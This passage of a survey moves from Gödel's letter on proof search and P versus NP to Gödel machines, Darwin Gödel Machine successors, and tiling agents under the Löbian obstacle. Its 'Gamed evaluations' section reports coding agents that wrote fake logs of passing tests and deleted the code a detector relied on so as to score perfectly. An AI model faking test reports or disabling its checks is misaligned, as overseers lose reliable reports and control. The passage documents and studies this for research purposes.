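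Pudlák and Jan Krajíček conjectured that for every consistent T there is a consistent system S for which the length of T's shortest proof of Con(S, n) grows faster than any polynomial in n. A natural candidate for S is the stronger system T + Con(T). The conjecture is still open, and a proof of it would also settle the question that Gödel's letter raised.

### Gödel's letter to von Neumann

In March 1956 Gödel wrote to von Neumann about a machine that takes a formula of first-order logic and a number n, and decides whether the formula has a proof of n symbols. Such a machine is easy to build, since it can try every string of n symbols. Let φ(n) be the number of steps the machine takes in the worst case. Gödel asked how fast φ(n) grows for the best possible machine.

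Gödel noted that φ(n) must grow at least in proportion to n. If it grew no faster than a constant times n, or even n², he thought a machine could completely replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. Mathematicians would only have to choose n large enough that, if the machine found no proof, further thought about the problem would be pointless. This is compatible with the undecidability of first-order logic, because the machine searches only for proofs of the chosen length.

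For example, a proof of a billion symbols would fill about a thousand thick books. If φ(n) were n², the machine would need 10¹⁸ steps to decide whether a proof of that length exists, which would take the largest supercomputers about a second. Trying every string of that length would take at least 2 to the power of a billion steps.

Gödel thought it quite possible that φ(n) grows this slowly. If there are N strings to try, n is proportional to log N, so he was asking whether a machine could reduce N steps to about log N or (log N)². He pointed out that some calculations in number theory allow reductions of this size. No reply from von Neumann is known.

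### P versus NP

Gödel's letter anticipated *P versus NP*, which became the central question of theoretical computer science. The question is whether two classes of problems, P and NP, are the same. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a constant multiple of some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of length n is in NP, if we count n towards the length of the input, because the proof is the certificate.

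The standard example of a problem in NP is 3-SAT. Its input is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", each with three variables or their negations. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. 3-SAT is *NP-complete*, so if it is in P, every other problem in NP is too.

A fast proof finder would solve 3-SAT. If a formula is satisfiable, PA has a short proof of this, consisting of a satisfying assignment and a check of each clause. If the formula is unsatisfiable, a consistent PA does not prove otherwise. So Gödel's φ(n) can be polynomial only if P = NP, and the converse also holds.

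Most complexity theorists believe that P ≠ NP. The question was still open in early December 2026, after a year in which AI systems had settled many other famous problems.

Resolving whether P = NP would not by itself settle how hard it is to find proofs in practice. If P = NP but the best algorithm takes n¹⁰⁰ steps, an input of length 1,000 requires 10³⁰⁰ steps, about as many as 2¹⁰⁰⁰. If P ≠ NP, every program is slow on some statements, but mathematicians may not care about any of those statements.

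In 1973, Leonid Levin described a program that finds proofs in polynomial time if P = NP. It runs all possible programs side by side, gives the shorter ones more time, and passes everything they print to a proof checker. If the best proof-finding program is L bits long, Levin's is slower by a factor of about 2ᴸ. That factor does not depend on the statement being proved, so it does not affect whether the time is polynomial, but for a 1,000-bit program it is about 10³⁰¹.

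The conjecture of Krajíček and Pudlák would imply P ≠ NP. To see why, suppose that P = NP. Then some fast program correctly decides, for any system S and number n, whether S has a contradiction with n symbols or fewer. Let T be PA plus an axiom stating that this program is always right. For every consistent S, T can prove Con(S, n) by writing out the program's run, which has polynomial length. T is then a counterexample to the conjecture.

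### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

P ≠ NP would mean only that 3-SAT takes more than polynomial time. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a stronger claim, the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH). It states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. The best known algorithms take about 1.307ⁿ steps, which fits the hypothesis.

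On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each released a proof, found by an AI model, that ETH is false. Simpler proofs soon followed, including an 18-page elementary one by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass that Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. The new algorithms take about 2 to the power of n/√(log n) steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent and, for general formulas, a further factor of log log n. The exponent is still large, but for large enough n it is smaller than cn for any fixed c > 0.

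*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's version works. The algorithm turns the problem of counting satisfying assignments into a sum over a network in which each pair of nodes shares a string of bits. It then rewrites the requirement that the two nodes agree on their string as a combination of terms that are each easy to evaluate, merges groups of nodes, and repeats. Each level squares the number of nodes K, which doubles log K, and reduces the exponent per bit by a factor of √2. The exponent therefore falls only in proportion to 1/√(log K), so the network must be gigantic before the saving is substantial.

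The table compares several rates of growth. Logarithms are to base 2, and all hidden constants are set to 1, which makes the new algorithms look much better than they are.

| Input size n | Exponential, 2ⁿ | New kind, 2^(n/√(log n)) | 2^(√n) | Polynomial, n² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10³⁰ | 5 × 10¹¹ | 1,024 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 10³⁰¹ | 10⁹⁵ | 3 × 10⁹ | 10⁶ |
| 1,000,000 | 10^301,030 | 10^67,400 | 10³⁰¹ | 10¹² |

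A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need 10⁷⁷ seconds for the 10⁹⁵ steps in the second row, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

With realistic constants, the new algorithms are slower than the old ones on any formula anyone could write down. Majdoddin estimates that Anthropic's algorithm overtakes the best earlier methods for general 3-SAT only at about 2 to the power of 2.2 trillion variables. His improvements lower this to 2 to the power of 8.6 billion, a number with about 2.6 billion digits. For the easier problem of counting solutions to formulas with as many clauses as variables, they lower the threshold from 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses to 2⁴²⁰, or about 10¹²⁶. He also proves, in a simplified model of the running time, that a broad class of similar algorithms cannot gain anything for general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, however well they are tuned.

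### What the refutation changes for proof search

The refutation leaves P versus NP open. P = NP would require an exponent proportional to log n, and n/√(log n) is far larger. The refutation is even consistent with the *Satisfiability Hypothesis*, an older conjecture that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt made in 1990. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm solves the general satisfiability problem for inputs of length L in about 2 to the power of L¹⁻ᵋ steps, for any ε above zero. This rules out running times like the 2^(√n) in the table. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many results about the hardness of other problems still hold, with only slightly weaker bounds, if one assumes this hypothesis instead of ETH.

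A faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not automatically speed up the solution of other NP problems. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow gives the travelling salesman problem as an example. Translating it into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the faster algorithm brings no benefit.

A hypothetical machine that guesses a proof and checks it in t steps can be translated into a 3-SAT formula with about t log t variables, but solving that formula with the new algorithm takes longer than trying every guess. Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, avoid this problem by cutting the machine's run into short blocks, going through every way its reading heads could move between blocks, and applying a stronger form of the new algorithm to each. An ordinary program can therefore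 simulate any such machine in about 2 to the power of t/√(log t) steps, again up to a constant in the exponent.

A program can therefore decide whether a proof of n symbols exists faster than by trying every string, provided that n is large enough and checking a proof takes a number of steps proportional to n. The gain disappears if checking takes n log n steps, for instance because the checker has to look up earlier lines. The exponent then becomes about n√(log n), which is worse than trying every string. Even when checking time is proportional to n, the program is far slower than the machine Gödel imagined.

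Impagliazzo told the news agency AFP, in an interview published in The Standard as *Shock, vindication, regret*, that almost everyone would see no immediate consequences. Programs already solve many large satisfiability problems, because the ones that arise in practice are usually much easier than the worst case. Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT who had long doubted ETH, makes this point in an interview excerpted in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*. Many proofs can also be found without a fast general method, and the AI systems that refuted ETH found theirs that way.

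## Programs that rewrite themselves after a proof

A *Gödel machine* is a program that looks for proofs about itself and changes its own code when it finds a proof that the change would help. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed it, and it remains theoretical. Since 2025, several working systems have taken its name, but they use tests instead of proofs.

### The parts of the machine

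*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer with a single life of T steps, where T may be unknown. Each step changes the computer's internal state s and may affect its environment, Env. The state includes all of the computer's software, which at first consists of a problem solver and a proof searcher running side by side. The problem solver deals with the environment and can be any learning program, however poor.

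The proof searcher works in a formal system A, whose axioms describe:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the state
- the rewards and costs, such as which inputs count as a reward
- whatever is known about the environment, which may be only that it follows some unknown probability distribution from a given set
- arithmetic and probability theory
- the initial state, including the initial software
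- the utility function u, which defines the machine's goal.

The axioms can describe the software that contains them, because a program can print its own code. The usual utility function is the expected total reward for the rest of the machine's life:

u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

where t is the current time and r(t) the reward at that time.

The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs, dividing its time among them by a version of Levin's method. These programs can extend a proof only by adding axioms, applying rules of inference or recording what the machine currently observes in its own memory. They can also write a candidate program, called *switchprog*, that may rewrite any of the software, including the proof searcher. The machine runs switchprog only after it proves the *target theorem*:

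u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

Here s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1) is the machine's state at time t₁ with switchbit set to 1, which makes the machine run switchprog. If the bit is 0, the machine keeps running its current software. The time t₁ is slightly in the future, to leave time for checking the proof. The theorem therefore states that switching at t₁ has a higher expected utility than not switching.

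### In what sense the rewrites are optimal

If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps searching, so the right-hand side of the target theorem includes the value of any better rewrite it would find later. Suppose a million steps remain and the machine earns 1 unit of reward per step. It has found a rewrite that would earn 2 units per step but delete the proof searcher, which rules out further improvements. Switching now yields 2 million units. If the machine would otherwise find a rewrite worth 3 units per step after 600,000 steps, waiting yields 600,000 + 3 × 400,000 = 1.8 million, and the target theorem is true. If it would find the better rewrite after 400,000 steps, waiting yields 2.2 million, and the target theorem is false.

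Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is *globally optimal*, by which he means that making it has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another. The rewrite is optimal only relative to the utility function, the axioms, the machine's resources and its present proof searcher. A far better program may exist, but it doesn't affect the comparison if the searcher would never find a proof in its favour. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself.

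Schmidhuber assumes only that the axiom system A is consistent, but the target theorems that A proves must also be true. Suppose A contains the false axiom that a certain lever will give a reward every time the machine presses it. A may still be consistent, but the machine could prove that it should delete most of its software and press the lever forever. Schmidhuber expects rewrites like this in environments where such an axiom is true.

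The comparison covers the rest of the machine's lifetime, so a proof that one rewrite is good must account for all the later rewrites it leads to. This prevents the machine from making a change that helps at first but leads to worse changes later. It also makes the proofs harder, especially when the rewrite changes the proof searcher, because, by Löb's theorem, the machine may be unable to prove that the new searcher is reliable.

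### Improvements that have no proof

A Gödel machine ignores any improvement it cannot prove useful, and the incompleteness theorems imply that such improvements can exist. For example, suppose a machine with axiom system A runs forever and tries to maximise its long-run average reward, and that rewards are never negative. One lever always gives half a unit of reward. Another gives a full unit until a search for a contradiction in A succeeds, and nothing after that. If A is consistent, the machine would do best to rewrite itself so that it always presses the second lever. But this rewrite can have a higher utility than carrying on only if the second lever gives rewards forever, which means that A is consistent. A proof in A that the rewrite has higher utility would therefore yield a proof in A of A's consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out.

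If the machine has a finite life, it needs to prove only that the search will not succeed within T steps. A can prove this by a finite check, though the proof may be too long to be useful. Schmidhuber similarly notes that Rice's theorem concerns programs with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a typical Gödel machine deals with a limited number of events.

A much more common problem is that nobody can write axioms that describe a complicated environment in enough detail. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. They give the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. A tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another, even though adding it seems bound to help.

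Schmidhuber anticipated part of this objection. The machine only has to prove which of the two utilities is higher, not calculate them. It may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to make the change. The proofs can also be about probabilities. He adds that if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, people cannot do much either.

That last reply is unconvincing because engineers usually test a change to a program instead of proving that it will help. A Gödel machine could also run experiments and use the results to prove that a rewrite raises its *expected* utility. But it would need axioms that connect the test results to what happens over the rest of its lifetime, and those axioms are just as hard to write.

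The search is also a problem because Levin's method can slow the machine down by an astronomical factor. Schmidhuber points out that the machine can rewrite its searcher to reduce this factor, but it has to find the first proof with the slow searcher.

*Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an attempt to build a Gödel machine. Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, had written a programming system called Sleight, in which a running program can inspect and modify itself about 50 million times a second. He considered self-inspection and self-modification solved, but was still working out how to describe the system's operation in a form it could reason about. It was also unclear how well existing theorem provers would handle proofs about running code that included the prover itself, and Löb's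 theorem was another possible obstacle.

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), there was no feasible implementation until agents based on powerful language models arrived. But the best-known of these agents, described next, do not look for proofs.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents, which at first contains only one. Each agent consists of Python code around a language model that never changes. The code determines what instructions the model gets, which tools it can use and how it goes about a task. The first agent could only run commands and view or overwrite files. The system then repeats four steps:

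1. Choose a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
2. Have the parent examine the logs of its own test results and propose a new feature.
3. Have the parent add this feature to a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on programming tasks, and add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

An agent can enter the archive without outscoring its parent. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents.

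Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real problems in Python projects, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system had added more precise editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best. Progress was slower when the original agent made all the changes or when the system always modified its latest agent instead of keeping an archive.

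The improvements carried over to another model. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved agent scored 59.5%. The improvements also transferred between benchmarks, but unevenly. The agent evolved on SWE-bench doubled the first agent's score on Polyglot, to 28.9%, but the agent evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only to 24.5%.

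### Gamed evaluations

During these experiments the language model sometimes wrote as if it had used a tool when it had not. In one case it wrote a log of six passing tests that it had never run. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by the company that co-developed the system, explains that the log became part of the text the model worked from, so the agent later treated its changes as tested.

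Zhang and colleagues then had the system try to fix this problem. They inserted markers into the record whenever an agent really used a tool. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, it was imitating a tool. Agents scored up to 2 points for avoiding this and for actually using tools. One agent scored 1.67 through genuine improvements. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two modifications in its line of descent, by removing the code that recorded the markers, so the detector had nothing to find. Its instructions were not to change the markers.

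Zhang and colleagues hid the checking code from the agents while the agents modified themselves, and report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the code was visible. They caught the cheating because the archive preserves every change.

Requiring a proof would not have prevented this. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain input equals 11. A Gödel machine with that axiom would have a provably good reason to produce the input itself, if it could. Schmidhuber notes that the machine cannot adopt a bogus utility function, because it must first prove that the replacement is better according to the present one. This requirement protects the utility function from later changes but does not help if the function was badly chosen.

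### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that agents better at programming are also better at improving themselves. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, 2026) reports only a weak connection between the two. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the score that the Darwin Gödel Machine used to choose parents had a correlation of 0.285 with the best result among an agent's descendants.

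The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore pools the test results of an agent and all its descendants. Suppose one agent passes 5 of 10 tests and its only child passes 3 of 10. Another agent passes 4 of 10, and its two children pass 6 and 8 of 10. The first agent scores better on its own, but the system is more likely to build on the second, because the second agent's family has passed 18 of 30 tests (60%) and the first agent's family has passed 8 of 20 (40%). In a version designed to avoid counting the same results twice, this estimate had a correlation of 0.778 with the descendants' best result.

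Starting from an agent that solved 40% of the 60 tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%. The difference is only two tasks, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine used less than half the computing time. In a longer run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, it improved a stronger starting agent from 53.2% to 61.4%.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a system could make the same choices as a Gödel machine if it had the exact expected score of an agent's best descendant. The theorem assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that every modification takes the same resources and that finding proofs takes none. Schmidhuber's machine has one life, earns rewards throughout it and spends part of it searching for proofs. The theorem leaves out much of what made the original problem hard, and the real system has only an estimate of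 the expected score.

Small sets of tests also make it easy to mistake luck for improvement. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) offer a compromise between proof and testing. Their system accepts a change only if it passes a statistical test, and it limits the total risk of error across all tests. For instance, it could allow a 2.5% risk on the first test and halve it with each further test. The chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement is then at most 5%, however long the system runs, provided the tests are valid. But "improvement" means a better result on the chosen evaluation, so the method does not stop an agent from gaming that evaluation.

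### The successors of 2026

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the procedure for modifying agents editable too. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) also lets the system improve its evaluators. Its coding agents evolve alongside agents that review code, and the system uses the reviewers' verdicts to help choose which coding agents to build on.

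A reviewer that changes could easily become too lenient, so the system keeps each reviewer fixed for a period. A new reviewer then replaces it only if it does better than the old one on a fixed set of code changes already labelled as accepted or rejected. After a replacement, the system discards all scores that depended on the old reviewer. New reviewers also earn credit for rejecting AI-written changes that the old one had accepted.

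Iacob and colleagues tested this with GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, using tasks not used in the search. The table shows the percentage of tasks the model solved at three reasoning-effort settings.

| Agent | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra with a standard agent | 68.8 | 76.8 | 83.0 |
| Evolved with fixed evaluators | 75.0 | 78.6 | 82.1 |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | 82.1 | 85.7 | 85.7 |

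At the low setting, self-modification helped about as much as switching the standard agent to the high setting. With both agents at the high setting, the gain from self-modification was only 2.7 percentage points.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain with a much smaller model. Its agents decide what to change by comparing several attempts, either their own at different tasks or another agent's at the same task. On the 60 Polyglot tasks used to guide the search, the score rose from 50.8% to 93.2%, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9%. On unseen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, the same agent improved from 16.7% to 26.7%.

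### What the newer machines share with the original

Like Schmidhuber's machine, these systems read and rewrite their own code, and an improved version can make the next improvement. The Huxley-Gödel Machine and its successors also try to evaluate a change by its long-term effects.

The newer systems drop the original's main rule, that nothing changes without a proof, and its guarantee that each rewrite is better than waiting. They also cannot rewrite everything. All of those tested here leave the language model unchanged. The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot edit the process that chooses parents and maintains the archive, and in the Red Queen Gödel Machine the code that runs the search and calculates scores is fixed. But an archive lets them recover from a bad change, whereas Schmidhuber's machine may have deleted the software it would need to undo one.

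In the original machine, the name "Gödel" refers to a formal system that can describe and reason about the program containing it. The newer machines have no such system. Incompleteness does not stop them from adopting a useful change that has no proof, but they can also adopt a harmful change that does well in the tests.

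## Why an agent has trouble trusting its successor

A Gödel machine that replaces its proof searcher must first prove that it will do better with the new one. Löb's theorem makes this difficult even when the new searcher is an exact copy of the old one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty, which they called the *Löbian obstacle*, in a 2013 paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They were studying *tiling agents*, which approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, so that one design repeats across generations like tiles on a floor.

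### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an agent takes an action only after finding a proof in a theory T that the action is safe. Write Safe(b) for "action b is safe" and □ for "T proves". The agent is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. It can read the successor's code, so T proves, for every action b:

1. If the successor takes b, then □Safe(b).

To approve the successor, the agent needs T to prove something slightly different:

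2. If the successor takes b, then Safe(b).

The obvious way to get from line 1 to line 2 is the principle:

3. □Safe(b) → Safe(b).

By Löb's theorem, T proves line 3 for an action only if it already proves that the action is safe. If T proves line 3 for every action, it also proves that every action is safe, and the agent's rule no longer excludes any action. Otherwise, the agent cannot approve its successor in this way.

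Even if the agent already knows that b would be a disaster, it can't rule out that the successor will find a proof of Safe(b). To do so, T would have to prove that Safe(b) has no proof in T. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so T would be proving its own consistency.

The problem is less absolute if the successor considers only proofs of up to n symbols. T can then prove that the successor's conclusions are true, because T can define truth for sentences of limited length. But the agent's own proof must be long if n is large, by the bound that Friedman and Pudlák found for consistency proofs.

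The agent could avoid line 3 by working out everything the successor will do and proving each action safe, but then the successor would be hardly more intelligent than the agent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore required the agent to approve its successor by general reasoning, without predicting particular actions. MIRI's researchers named this kind of reasoning *Vingean reflection*, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is to predict what something smarter than oneself will do. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) compares the agent to the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue. The programmers would have had to be world-class players themselves to foresee its moves, but they knew from its code that it was trying to win.

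### The procrastination paradox

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies an agent with a default action, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent accepts a suggestion only if it comes with a proof in T that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent's designers can justify this design by arguing that the agent takes either the default action or an alternative that T proves is at least as good, and that T's theorems are true. The agent cannot use the same argument to justify a successor of the same design, because it would need T to prove that T's theorems are true.

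Letting the agent assume that everything provable in T is true makes T inconsistent and also leads to bad decisions. Suppose the agent's only goal is that a certain button gets pressed at some time. It can press the button now, or wait and face the same choice a moment later. The agent reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. Since the button gets pressed in both cases, the agent concludes that waiting does no harm. The same reasoning applies at every later moment, so the agent never presses the button.

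Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*. If T is ZFC, the agent cannot complete the argument for waiting, so it presses the button. The Löbian obstacle is useful here, and anyone who removes it has to make sure the agent doesn't start procrastinating.

### Trust that runs out

The simplest fix is to have each successor use a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus a reflection principle, axioms stating that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ contains the version of line 3 that the agent needs. That successor can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and cannot approve another successor.

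Even if an agent starts with an infinite index, it can approve only a finite chain of rewrites. Let T_ω be the theory that combines T₀, T₁, T₂ and all the rest. An agent that uses T_ω can approve a successor that uses Tₙ for any n, but it has to pick a specific n. If it picks a million, a million rewrites remain after the first. Larger infinite indices only postpone this choice, because every decreasing sequence of ordinals, the numbers used for such indices, is finite.

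The successors also lose mathematical ability. Suppose the chain of theories is built up from PA instead of ZFC. For each starting number, PA proves that the Goodstein sequence ends at zero, and PA also proves that such a PA proof exists for every starting number. T₁ adds to PA the principle that whatever PA proves is true, so T₁ proves that all Goodstein sequences end at zero. The last agent in the chain has only PA and cannot prove this.

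### Theories that do not run out

If the indices went up instead of down, the agents would never reach the end of the sequence, but T₀ would be inconsistent. Suppose each Tₙ has axioms stating that whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. T₀ can show that any proof in T₀ becomes a proof in T₁ when every index in it goes up by one. T₀ also proves that T₁'s theorems are true, so it proves that its own theorems are true, at least those that do not mention the indices. By Löb's theorem, T₀ is therefore inconsistent.

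Herreshoff blocked this argument by adding a condition. In his version, the axioms of Tₙ state that whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true *if n is not the number of a proof of a contradiction in ZF*. Tₙ can check this condition for its own n in finitely many steps, so every agent can rely on its successor. But the argument from raising the indices requires T₀ to prove the condition for all n, which T₀ cannot do because that would amount to proving that ZF is consistent.

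However, the theories prove something false. T₀ proves that the condition fails for some n, and so that ZF is inconsistent. It is consistent but unsound, much like PA plus ¬Con(PA). *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a post on a MIRI workshop, points out that an agent with these theories also procrastinates, because at every stage its theory proves that a later version will press the button.

Benja Fallenstein then constructed an infinite sequence of *sound* theories in which each proves that the next can be relied on, but only for statements that every number has a certain property, where a program can check each number. If the environment is computable, one such statement is "for every t, the AI has not destroyed the world by time t". A consistent theory never proves a false statement of this form, because if the statement failed for some number, the theory could verify the failure by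 a finite calculation and would contradict itself.

"The button will get pressed eventually" does not have this form, so an agent cannot use a successor's proof of it as a reason to wait. The method therefore doesn't cover every goal. Fallenstein and Soares show how to extend it to an agent that maximises a total of rewards between 0 and 1, where later rewards count for less so that the total is finite. An action is at least as good as the default exactly when, for all times s and t, the reward it earns up to s plus the most it could earn after s is at least what the default earns up to t. If the rewards are computable, a finite calculation can check each case, so the statement has the required form.

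The *parametric* approach, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper also describes, lets all generations use exactly the same theory. Add to PA a symbol k for an unspecified whole number, and call the new theory P. Its extra axioms state, for each formula φ:

If k > 0 and P proves φ(k), then φ(k − 1).

The agent now takes an action only if P proves that the action is safe for the next k steps. Suppose k is greater than zero and the successor takes an action b. P then proves that b is safe for k steps, so by the axiom b is safe for k − 1 steps. Building the successor takes one step, so the whole plan is safe for k steps. If k is zero, the successor acts after the period that the agent must prove safe. The agent can therefore prove that building the successor is safe for k steps, and the successor can later prove the same about its own successor.

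P is consistent because its axioms don't fix the value of k. They hold trivially if k is 0. If they all hold when k is n, P's theorems are true when k is n, which is what the new axiom requires when k is n + 1. The axioms therefore hold for every whole number k, so whatever P proves safe for k steps is safe for any number of steps.

This approach also prevents procrastination. Suppose the goal is to get the button pressed within k steps. If k is 0, the agent can achieve this only by pressing it now. P does not prove that k is above 0, so the agent cannot prove that waiting achieves the goal. Still, it is unclear what k could mean for a real agent, which would have to reason with a number whose value it can never learn.

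### An implementation in a proof assistant

HOL4 is a proof assistant, software that helps people write formal proofs and checks them. It uses higher-order logic (HOL), which has functions and sets as well as numbers. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a reflection principle in HOL4. They described HOL inside HOL itself and wrote software that, for a given statement, proves "if HOL proves this statement, then it is true".

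The second incompleteness theorem implies that HOL cannot prove this without an extra assumption. Fallenstein and Kumar assume that there is a *strongly inaccessible cardinal*, an infinite size so large that the usual ways of building bigger sets from smaller ones never reach it. This assumption provides a universe of sets in which all of HOL's theorems are true. But the proofs that HOL evaluates this way cannot make the same assumption, so the principle works only once.

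To use it repeatedly, Fallenstein and Kumar adapted the parametric approach. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. Let L(t) be the assumption that there are t strongly inaccessible cardinals. The system installs version v only if it receives a proof in HOL that, for every t, L(t) implies Safe(t, v). They show that if there is such a proof, then L(t + 1) implies Safe(t, v) for every t.

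The original system is safe for t + 1 updates if it works correctly until the first update and every version it may install is safe for t updates. So L(t + 1) implies that the original system is safe for t + 1 updates. Each new version needs the same kind of statement, so the argument can be repeated for the next update, even if that update changes the proof checker.

This resembles the chain from T₇ down to T₀ in that a guarantee for seven updates requires seven inaccessible cardinals. But nobody has to choose the number of updates in advance. Guaranteeing safety for any number of updates requires assuming L(t) for every t, which follows from the existence of a *Mahlo cardinal*, a still larger infinite size that set theorists often study. The software, about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of proofs, produces the reflection principles, but Fallenstein and Kumar left the self-modifying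 system itself for later work.

### Trusting a copy or a notebook

An agent may also need to trust its own past reasoning. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* gives the example of an agent that proves an important theorem, P, and writes it in a notebook because its memory is full. When the agent reads the notebook a week later, it can infer that it once proved P, and therefore □P. To get from □P to P, it needs the principle that Löb's theorem rules out.

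The mathematician Nik Weaver suggested that the agent should act on □P, □□P and so on as if each were P. This solves the notebook problem, but it doesn't help an agent that sees an exact copy of itself make a difficult decision and wants to save time by doing the same. The agent can prove that the copy proved the statement "this decision is safe" with some number of boxes in front, but it can't prove what that number was.

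The parametric approach does not let the agent imitate its copy either. When the copy proves that an action is safe for k steps, the agent can conclude only that the action is safe for k − 1 steps. Building a successor takes one step, which makes up the difference, but imitating a copy involves no such step.

Perhaps an agent should be wary of imitation anyway. A commenter on the post noted that someone could tell the agent it is about to take some action. If the agent inferred that the action must be safe, it would take the action, whatever it was. The post's author therefore added the condition that the copy must have reached its decision by itself.

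### Tiling without proofs

An agent that weighs probabilities does not need a proof before it acts, and Löb's theorem does not directly apply to it. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) look for conditions under which such an agent would leave future decisions to its future self. By their definition, one decision-maker trusts another if it does not prefer to modify the other when it has the chance. They hope to eventually apply such results to people's trust in AI systems.

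Demski and colleagues consider agents that use *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it made any observations. In one version, UDT 1.1, the agent starts by choosing a policy that gives a response to every possible observation. Demski and colleagues assume that the environment is *fair*, meaning that only the agent's outward behaviour affects its utility. For any policy that involves self-modification, some policy without it leads to the same behaviour and is therefore equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

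The proof is short because an agent that has already planned its response to everything has no later decisions to trust. To study trust, Demski and colleagues therefore turn to an earlier version, UDT 1.0, in which the agent works out each response only when it needs it. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose twice between a red and a green button, without remembering its first choice. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is 80% likely to be red, red is worth $4 on average and green only $2, so it chooses red. It would do better to turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent.

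Demski and colleagues prove that a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if there are no coordination problems of this kind and some further assumptions hold. They assume that each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one observation. The agent must also know which rule it will use for its later decision, but it need not know what it will decide. Finally, it must expect the later decision to be worth at least as much as the best combination of the two choices that it could evaluate now. Demski and colleagues compare this requirement to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

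*Tiling Without Omniscience* weakens the requirement by allowing the agent to underestimate its later decision by some amount ε. The agent may then prefer a self-modification, but never by more than ε, because the rest of the proof does not increase the error. The agent will come to trust itself only if the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns, uniformly across all the modifications it could make.

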